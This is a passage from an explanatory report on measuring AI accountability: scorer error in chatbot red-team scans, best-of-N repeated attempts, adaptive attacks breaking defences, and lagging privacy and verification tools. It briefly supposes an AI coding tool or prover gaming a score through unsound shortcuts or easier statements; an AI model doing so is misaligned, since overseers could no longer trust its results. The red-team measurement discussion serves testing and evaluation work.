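Small scoring errors can dominate a report when real failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 (2%) are harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). It would flag about 18 harmful responses and 49 harmless ones, so the report would show a failure rate of about 6.7% instead of 2%.

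It flags 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 67 flagged responses, so the report gives a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged responses are harmless.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

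If the developer fixed every harmful response, the same scorer would still report a failure rate of 5%. A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This correction depends heavily on the assumed specificity, though. For the same report, the true rate would be 0.8% if the specificity were 94% and 3.1% if it were 96%.

The scorer's errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on 50% of attacks, and the scorer judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it misses more failures from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second, so the average reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

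Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* publishes error rates for PyRIT's scorers. The top-ranked scorer in the May 2026 version uses an LLM to judge whether the model refused, and counts anything else as a successful attack. This scorer was right 83% of the time. Its published scores correspond to 395 test responses, in which it caught 183 of 191 successful attacks but also counted 58 of 204 unsuccessful ones as successful. With those error rates, the scan in the example would report a failure rate of about 30% instead of 2%. The scorer would probably do better on a real scan, which would contain a larger share of plain refusals that are easy to recognise.

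Microsoft ranked the scorers by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of real successes that the scorer flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This scorer's F1 was 0.85. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses the same measure for its detectors and calls any score above 0.8 "excellent". But precision depends on how common real failures are, so a scorer rated excellent on a balanced test set can still produce mostly false alarms on a fairly safe model. garak's developers have not yet evaluated all of its detectors this way.

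### How much scorers disagree

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight scorers on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one attack. A researcher had labelled 48 of the responses (4.6%) as successful attacks. The table shows four of the scorers.

| Scorer | Real successes found (of 48) | False alarms | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
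| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed most of the successful attacks and often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Its total looks reasonable only because these errors nearly cancelled out.

The choice of scorer also changed which model looked safer. Human labels gave similar success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, respectively.

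The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When one LLM judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or higher, but 1.3% counting only scores of 5.

Some of these disagreements reflect different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. Wan and colleagues also had only one person label the responses. Large differences were more reliable. Under all eight scorers, a second attack, which altered the model itself, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher.

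garak has similar problems. Erez and colleagues compared the default detectors in version 0.13.2 with an LLM judge on 25 categories of attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six. In those 22 categories, the default detectors were right 72% of the time and the LLM judge 89%. The default detectors did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would be a mistake.

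That comparison treated another LLM's answers as correct. The LLM agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, but both may have made some of the same mistakes. Version 0.18.0 may also perform differently.

LLM judges can fail to follow their scoring instructions. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested a judge that was instructed to treat replies as harmless if they agreed to help but then provided nothing. The judge gave such replies an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1.

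*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample. But another automated judge had already flagged every response in the study, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases rather than to a whole scan.

Judges can do better even on difficult cases. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers checked responses to prompts on which a judge had rated two similar models differently. They agreed with the judge on 91% of responses to dangerous requests and 79% of responses to harmless requests that the model might have refused. Judges' accuracy varies so much that they need testing on the particular models and attacks in a scan.

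### One attempt or 392

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker can simply keep trying. If an attack has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues chose this number because of a published comparison of two attacks, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate used the best of 392 responses to each request and the second used a single response, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

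They also turned up the randomness setting on a Llama 2 model, sent it 160 unmodified requests and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repeating a plain request is clearly a strong attack.

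Many of those requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten that the earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity, and judged that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy banned. A model that answers the other nine may be working as intended.

Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses as successful attacks and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. Some attacks make thousands of attempts and keep whatever the scorer flags. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind appeared the most effective but was the least effective after correcting for false alarms.

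### What a clean scan is worth

In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. A clean scan therefore shows that the attacks it included failed, but a determined attacker may still succeed with others.

A few attempts can also miss failures by chance. If a model gives five safe responses to a prompt, its true failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 300 safe responses, the limit falls to 1%. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, gives this as one reason to automate tests.

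| | Robust accuracy of a classifier | Scan of a language model | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Changes that the attack tried within a stated radius | Prompts that the tool sent | Every input in the specification |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A response that the scorer flags | An output that breaks the specification |
| What a good result leaves open | A better attack may succeed | A better attack may succeed, or the scorer may have missed failures | The specification or the verifier may be wrong |

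False alarms in a scan can push the pass rate below the model's true robustness, so the pass rate, unlike robust accuracy, isn't even a reliable upper limit on it. Individual failures are better evidence, since a person can read a flagged response and decide whether it is harmful. Verifiers can't yet provide a robustness proof for a deployed chatbot.

A scan report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and compare the results:

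- **Model:** the exact version and the test date, along with any filters or other safeguards around it.
- **Settings:** the developer's standing instructions to the model, the randomness setting and the maximum response length.
- **Attempts:** the prompts, the number of responses to each, and whether one failure counts against the whole prompt.
- **Scorer:** the definition of harm, the judge's model version and instructions, the cutoff, and the error rates on human-labelled responses.

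Researchers often don't fully report how they test language models. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on such testing and found that 23 didn't define harm. PyRIT makes scorer setups easier to track by giving each one an identifier based on details such as its instructions, model and randomness setting. The identifier changes if any of these details change.

A hospital choosing between two chatbots should run the same scan on both and have clinicians label a random sample of each chatbot's responses, including some that the scorer cleared. Checking only the flagged responses would reveal the scorer's false alarms but not the failures it missed.

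## Why does tooling for accountability lag behind other machine learning software?

Free libraries exist for almost every kind of check a hospital might want to run on its neural network, but they have far fewer users and maintainers than the software that builds and runs models. The causes differ between privacy libraries, verifiers and robustness tests.

### Counting downloads, releases and people

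The table compares PyPI downloads of PyTorch, a privacy library and a robustness library over 30 days in 2026. The figures come from pepy.tech's pages for *torch*, *opacus* and *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

| Library | Purpose | Downloads in 30 days | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Building and training networks | 87,215,356 | 2.12.0, 13 May 2026 |
| Opacus | Private training | 100,825 | 1.6.0, 5 May 2026 |
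| ART | Attacks and defences | 27,716 | 1.20.1, 7 July 2025 |

PyTorch had about 865 times as many downloads as Opacus and 3,100 times as many as ART.

The same gap appears with vLLM, a library that runs language models for many users at once. In mid-2024, when vLLM was a year old, Ecosyste.ms' *vllm* page recorded 408,227 downloads a month. A later Ecosyste.ms count, probably from 2025, was 4.7 million. According to PyPI's *vLLM* page, more than 2,000 people have contributed to it. By comparison, Ecosyste.ms' *opacus* page listed 76 contributors in 2024, and Beam, a site that tracks AI projects, listed 145 for ART in May 2026.

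ART releases have also slowed. They come a little over a month apart on average, according to Release Alert, but in June 2026 the newest was 11 months old.

Developers usually install auto_LiRPA, the bound propagation library, directly from its code repository, so PyPI's download counts are a poor measure of its use. The tools that depend on it, which include α,β-CROWN, SuperSimple and CROWN-Reach, are a better indication of its influence.

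Download counts are an imperfect measure of use because many downloads are automatic. Software projects often install a fresh copy of every library each time they test a change. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations also keep a complete copy, or mirror, of PyPI that automatically downloads each new release. PyTorch 1.10.2, a version from early 2022, had 14.6 million downloads in one quarter of 2026, about three times as many as Opacus has had in its whole history. A few automated systems probably account for most of those PyTorch downloads.

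Trends are even less certain, because sites count downloads differently. PyPI Stats' *torch* page listed 57.1 million PyTorch downloads for 30 days in spring 2026, about a third fewer than pepy.tech counted a few weeks later. Opacus had 128,118 monthly downloads in the 2024 count, and ClickPy listed about 33,000 for ART in May 2025. Both figures are higher than the 2026 ones, but the differences are smaller than the gap between trackers, so they don't show that either library is losing users. They also give no sign of growth like vLLM's.

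Some of the gap is also to be expected. A company may install vLLM on a thousand servers, whereas an auditor needs only one copy of ART to attack the finished network. Opacus requires PyTorch, but most PyTorch users have no personal data to protect. The counts show that these libraries have small communities, which affects how quickly someone fixes a bug, but not how many more users they should have.

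### What Brundage and colleagues expected in 2020

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues argued that AI developers had published many ethical principles but given outsiders few ways to check whether developers followed them. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep it safe, and a manufacturer's publicity could not replace these. They wanted AI developers to make claims specific enough for evidence to count for or against them.

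They gave three reasons for the slow adoption of privacy tools. Typical AI developers lacked the skills to use the techniques. There were no common standards for evaluating the techniques, so a buyer could not easily tell a strong method from a weak one. And the open-source projects that might have made them easier to use lacked stable funding. Their main recommendation was that developers build, share and use suites of privacy tools, and measure how well the tools perform against common standards.

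The skills problem has eased since then but not disappeared. With Opacus, developers can add private training to existing code in a few lines. But people can still misuse such code without noticing, as shown by the six failed runs behind Opacus issue 820 and the widespread use of shuffled batches.

Progress on standards has been uneven. NIST's guidelines explain how to evaluate a claim of differential privacy, and verification tools use common file formats and have a yearly competition. Privacy libraries have no comparable competition, and most speed tests come from the libraries' own developers.

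Brundage and colleagues worried about funding, and the later histories of the five privacy projects they named suggest that they were right, but also that money alone isn't enough. Intel could easily have afforded to keep nGraph-HE going, but a large company's library depends on the company's priorities, which can change when it reorganises a product or a research team moves on.

### How much of the lag is inherent?

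Verification is NP-complete, so better code is unlikely to make it fast on every network. In practice, a verifier may run out of memory before it runs out of time, because standard bound propagation code has to fit its matrices on one graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

These matrices can be much larger than the network. To bound one layer in terms of an earlier one, the program may store a coefficient for every pair of neurons between them. If each layer has 100,000 neurons, that makes 10 billion coefficients, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A convolutional layer of that size might have only a few thousand weights. The program can bound the neurons in smaller groups to save memory, but this takes longer.

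Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods developed for training large models. One splits the matrices between processors, and with two processors it roughly halved the peak memory on each. But the number of coefficients grows with the square of the layer's width, so halving the memory allows layers only about 1.4 times as wide. The bounds also became looser. Verifiers therefore lag in ordinary engineering because techniques that are routine in training reached them late, but catching up brings limited gains.

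Few people use ART, and difficulty doesn't explain this well. Its gradient attacks need little beyond the gradients that PyTorch already calculates, and they work on networks far too large to verify. Private training is harder because it reduces accuracy and uses more memory, but a well-funded team used it to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, from scratch.

### Tools need something to check

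Almost all ordinary programs should satisfy many of the same properties. A C program should never read outside its own memory, for example, and a tool can check this without a specification from the developer. As a result, tools for checking ordinary programs have developed much further. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes a shared marketplace that two annual competitions already use, with more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators for ordinary programs.

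A neural network can miss a case of pneumonia without crashing or breaking any rule of its programming language. The closest thing to a universal property is that small changes to an input shouldn't change the answer, which helps explain why so many verification benchmarks test it. Even then, someone has to choose how large a change to allow and which inputs to check. Developers have no agreed equivalent for general-purpose chatbots.

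Connecting a verifier to the rest of a system is a separate obstacle. Daggitt (2025) reports in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* that verification algorithms made impressive progress over a decade on simple properties of small and medium-sized networks, but were harder to deploy than expected. An engineer who wants to show that a drone stays in its lane needs a proof about the network, a model of how the drone moves and a way to combine the two. These usually belong to separate programs that define numbers and proofs differently. Daggitt and several collaborators developed the Vehicle language to connect them.

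The lack of specifications fits what has happened with verifiers, but it can't explain the whole lag. Private training remains rare even though differential privacy has had a precise, widely accepted definition since 2006. A developer still has to choose ε and decide what counts as one record, but doesn't have to invent a property.

### The developer pays and someone else benefits

Suppose the company can sell the hospital a network that is 92% accurate or a privately trained one that is 88% accurate. The hospital buys the more accurate one. Private training would have protected the earlier patients whose records trained the network, but they take no part in the sale, and the company would have lost the contract. Better software could narrow the accuracy gap, but as long as any gap remains, the company has a reason to leave privacy out.

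Robustness tests have a similar problem even though they don't affect the network's accuracy. A company that tests an ordinary image classifier with AutoAttack may find the classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero. If competitors publish no figure, publishing its own would only hurt sales. The company gains from testing only if buyers ask every supplier for the result.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that making claims checkable would reduce the pressure on developers to cut corners, but that regulators and standards organisations would also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

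Industrial use supports this explanation, since companies seem most interested in these tools when a failure would hurt them. Car and aircraft suppliers can face recalls and lawsuits, and some of them have taken part in verification research. Slides from Continental (2026), a German car parts manufacturer, present a verifier designed to cover rounding errors regardless of the order in which a machine adds numbers. This matters to a company whose software has to run on several kinds of chip.

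Tools for testing language models fit the pattern too. A company whose chatbot gives out dangerous instructions or leaks a customer's data can lose business within days, so it benefits directly from finding such weaknesses first.

### Small teams and changing frameworks

Ladner and colleagues list the developers of each of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition. Twelve of the teams had five members or fewer. Most teams worked at universities, one belonged mainly to a French public research organisation, and one developer had no affiliation. None came from a company that builds large AI models.

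The leading tools also depend on software that isn't free for everyone. The listed requirements for the seven highest-ranked verifiers all include Gurobi, MATLAB or a closed-source licence, though some need Gurobi only for certain questions. The eighth, n2v, required none of these. Free academic licences reduce researchers' incentive to replace the commercial programs.

VNN-COMP has little money. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, and Safe Intelligence, which sells tools for validating neural networks, paid for the competition's computing in 2026. The competition offers sponsors space for their logos and invites them to fund cash prizes. Ladner and colleagues say that running every tool on Amazon's computers is expensive, and they published their evaluation platform partly so that teams could run early tests on their own machines.

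The sums involved are small by the standards of AI development. The time limits on all the questions in both tracks add up to 147.5 hours, so one full run of 13 tools would take at most about 1,900 machine-hours and, at roughly $3 an hour, cost less than $6,000. Repeated test runs add to the cost, but researchers who have to worry about sums this small can't easily pay engineers to maintain their software. The organisers also acknowledge research grants from American and German public bodies, including the US Air Force, but these usually support a few years of new research rather than permanent upkeep.

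These tools need upkeep because the frameworks they are built on keep changing. ClickPy's *torch* page listed 2.7.0 as PyTorch's newest version in May 2025, and a year later the newest was 2.12.0. Users don't all upgrade together, and in the quarter that pepy.tech covers, no version accounted for more than 28% of downloads. A library that supports four versions of PyTorch, three versions of Python and two kinds of processor has 24 combinations to test. Opacus issue 820 shows that a problem can appear in only some combinations.

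Changes to frameworks can't be the root cause of the lag, because vLLM also depends on PyTorch and keeps up with it. vLLM has 2,000 contributors, so someone usually notices a problem soon after a new PyTorch version comes out. Adapting to the same release can take a team of two weeks of work, and the student who wrote the original code may have graduated.

### What the rules ask for

Laws and standards could create the demand for accountability tools that buyers don't. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against several threats that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality.

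Article 15 doesn't set a perturbation radius, a minimum robust accuracy or a privacy budget, and it doesn't require a proof. Developers have to state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to publish a robustness score. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A company could use ART or a verifier as part of its evidence, or argue that other tests and safeguards were enough.

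Technical standards may eventually fill in these details. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard from 2023, already describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties. The deadline moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Medical devices such as the hospital's network would normally belong to the second group. The delay gives a company that was about to pay for robustness testing a reason to wait.

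NIST's guidelines on differential privacy help buyers judge suppliers' claims, but they don't require anyone to make such claims. They also don't set a maximum ε that would count as private. NIST wrote them in response to a US executive order of October 2023, which called for guidance that federal agencies could use. The president revoked that order in January 2025, and NIST published the final guidelines two months later.

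Aviation comes closer to requiring proofs. In its 2024 concept paper, which offers guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust, but they can use either formal methods or other kinds of evidence. The agency had already studied formal methods with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, using a network that predicts how much longer a mechanical part will last. Networks for the same kind of task now form a VNN-COMP benchmark with 62 questions.

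None of these documents requires a result from a privacy library, a verifier or an attack tool. Older standards for safety-critical software are stricter about evidence in general. According to *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), certification under DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars requires traceable evidence that the software behaves correctly. A supplier can't sell the product without that evidence, so it will pay for tools that help produce it. A hospital can create a little of the same pressure by specifying a robust accuracy, a radius and an ε in its purchase contract.

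### Where the tools are catching up

Commercial engineering software has begun to include verification. In 2026, MathWorks released an interface to α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, so engineers who design controllers in MATLAB can call it from there. This removes some of the integration work that Daggitt describes, at least for companies that pay for MATLAB. It may also bring in users who would never install a research tool from a code repository, and PyPI's download counts won't include them.

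Language model testing has grown much faster. Microsoft released PyRIT in early 2024, and both PyRIT and Nvidia's garak were under active development in 2026. By then, the older libraries for attacking image classifiers had slowed down or gone out of date. A shift in attention from image classifiers to chatbots therefore explains part of the apparent lag in robustness tools. This shift doesn't help a hospital with an X-ray classifier, but it shows that companies will support testing tools for problems they expect to face.

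### A verifier written mostly by Claude

The strongest evidence that small teams need not hold the field back is vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Bak described the project in July 2026 in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* describes vibe coding as telling a language model what a program should do and accepting the resulting code with little or no review.

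The program combines most of the methods that other verifiers use. It propagates bounds, tracks zonotopes and star sets, adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds as α-CROWN does, and solves mixed-integer programs. It also has a branch and bound solver that runs on graphics processors, which its developers describe as "maybe new". It entered every benchmark in both tracks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. In the main track, it settled only 56 fewer questions than α,β-CROWN, whose developers have worked on the underlying methods since 2018.

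Another tool from the same laboratory, nnenum, settled fewer than half as many questions as vibecheck. Bak also wrote the original nnenum, and Wehbe and others updated it for the 2026 competition.

Verification was an unusually good task for an AI coding tool. Most of the benchmarks came from earlier years, so the developers could run each new version of the program on thousands of realistic questions and compare its answers with published results. When the program reported a counterexample, they could run the network to confirm it. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on another large project, in which AI wrote a million lines of code and then refined them for a couple of months. Dix concludes that AI can produce very complex software if people give it proper direction and build a system to check its work. He acknowledges the objection that the AI in that project had an existing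 program to compare its results with.

The objection applies to vibecheck too. A new tool for a problem without public benchmarks would have much less to guide it. The project also had expert direction from Bak, who has helped organise the competition for years and has long experience of writing verifiers. Two people without that background might not have known which methods to combine or which results to distrust.

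The competition also does little to guard against false proofs, so a coding tool that tries to raise its score could introduce unintended, unsound shortcuts. There is some evidence that vibecheck avoided this, since it gave no wrong answers on SAT ReLU or SoundnessBench. But those tests cover only a few kinds of network, and the absence of errors elsewhere may be partly due to a lack of checking.

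### What cheap code leaves scarce

If AI reduces the effort of writing code, small teams could do work they had to put off, such as supporting new layers, testing more versions of PyTorch, or replacing a commercial solver with a free one. AI agents can also help people who don't know how to operate a verifier. For ordinary programs, SoSy-Lab has published instructions that let agents such as Claude Code list the available tools, choose a property, run a check and interpret the result. Similar instructions for neural networks should become easier to write as verifiers adopt the standard commands that come with VNN-LIB 2.0.

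Willison (2025) reports a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream programming. Kleppmann argues that AI-written code needs stronger checks and that AI also makes difficult proof languages easier to use. His prediction concerns ordinary software rather than neural networks, but both kinds of verification would benefit if more programmers learned to write specifications.

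Specifications remain hard to write because someone has to decide what the software should do. *AfterVibe* (2026) argues that people should mainly write specifications and leave the code to AI. It presents a system that extracts a specification from AI-written code, then tests the specification by having an AI rewrite the code from it alone. This can recover a lost description of what a program does, but a hospital would still have to decide whether the program should do that. If a network ignores the edges of every X-ray, an extracted specification might record that mistake as a requirement.

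Code is harder to trust when nobody has read it closely. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticises the assumption that formal work must be free of careless AI output. For example, a proof assistant may accept a proof of a badly chosen statement, and pressure to produce an accepted proof can push an AI system towards an easier statement. For neural network verifiers, the best answer is probably to separate the program that finds a proof from the program that checks it. AI could write and rewrite the first freely, while people carefully read the second, which can be much shorter. Because AI makes code easier to produce, checkable proofs are more valuable now than when experts wrote every verifier by hand.

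Maintaining software involves more than writing code. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. Cherny warns that without precautions the code can become a hard-to-maintain mess. He says Anthropic's precautions include automatic tests, daily searches for inputs that crash the program, and reviews of code and security. Few academic teams have all of these in place.

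Coding tools can solve only part of a problem like ART's security flaw. The code that loads model files lacks one PyTorch setting, which a programmer or an AI could add in a few seconds. But someone with authority over the project then has to check that older model files still load, approve the change and publish a release, and users have to install it.

Releasing a tool doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Even in ordinary programming, where bug-finding tools are mature and often free, companies have struggled to get developers to use them. A developer who sees a tool as causing delays and false alarms will turn it off. A verifier that cost little to develop but timed out on a fifth of a hospital's questions would face the same reaction.

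### Would more engineering close the gap?

One can argue that better code would not close the gap, at least for verification. Networks have grown much faster than verifiers' capacity to handle them. The largest network in the competition's main track, VGG-16, dates from the 2022 benchmark and has 138 million parameters. The largest open language models have about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. Parameter counts are a poor measure of difficulty, but transformers are also harder to verify than VGG-16 at any given size, and the properties people care about most have no formal definition. Better code could make each calculation several times faster, but it would not define those properties. The number of cases also doubles with every unstable neuron, so three or four more of them can cancel out a tenfold gain in speed.

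In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark takes this reasoning further and proposes not deploying the most powerful networks at all. People would use them to discover algorithms and knowledge, then have AI turn what the networks had learned into ordinary software with a proof of correctness. Tegmark points out that people, unlike cats, can write part of what they know as code, and he conjectures that neural networks will be able to write down a larger share of what they know as they become more intelligent. If so, tools for verifying networks directly would matter much less.

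The first argument is convincing for complete proofs about general-purpose chatbots, but it covers only part of the field. DP-SGD's guarantee comes from how a network was trained, so proving it doesn't require analysing what the network has learned, and the same mathematics works for a million parameters or a trillion. The obstacles to using DP-SGD are the computation it requires, lost accuracy and a lack of demand, and engineering work on ghost clipping and sharding has already reduced the computation. Attacks also scale to large models. Many networks that control machines are small enough for current verifiers, so better interfaces and clearer certification rules could already help with these networks.

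Tegmark's conjecture remains untested for tasks like reading X-rays. Programmers tried for decades to write explicit rules for recognising objects in images, and neural networks replaced those rules because they worked much better. An AI might eventually extract a readable program that detects pneumonia as accurately as the hospital's network. To prove that program correct, someone would still have to define which possible images show pneumonia, and radiologists sometimes disagree about the same X-ray.
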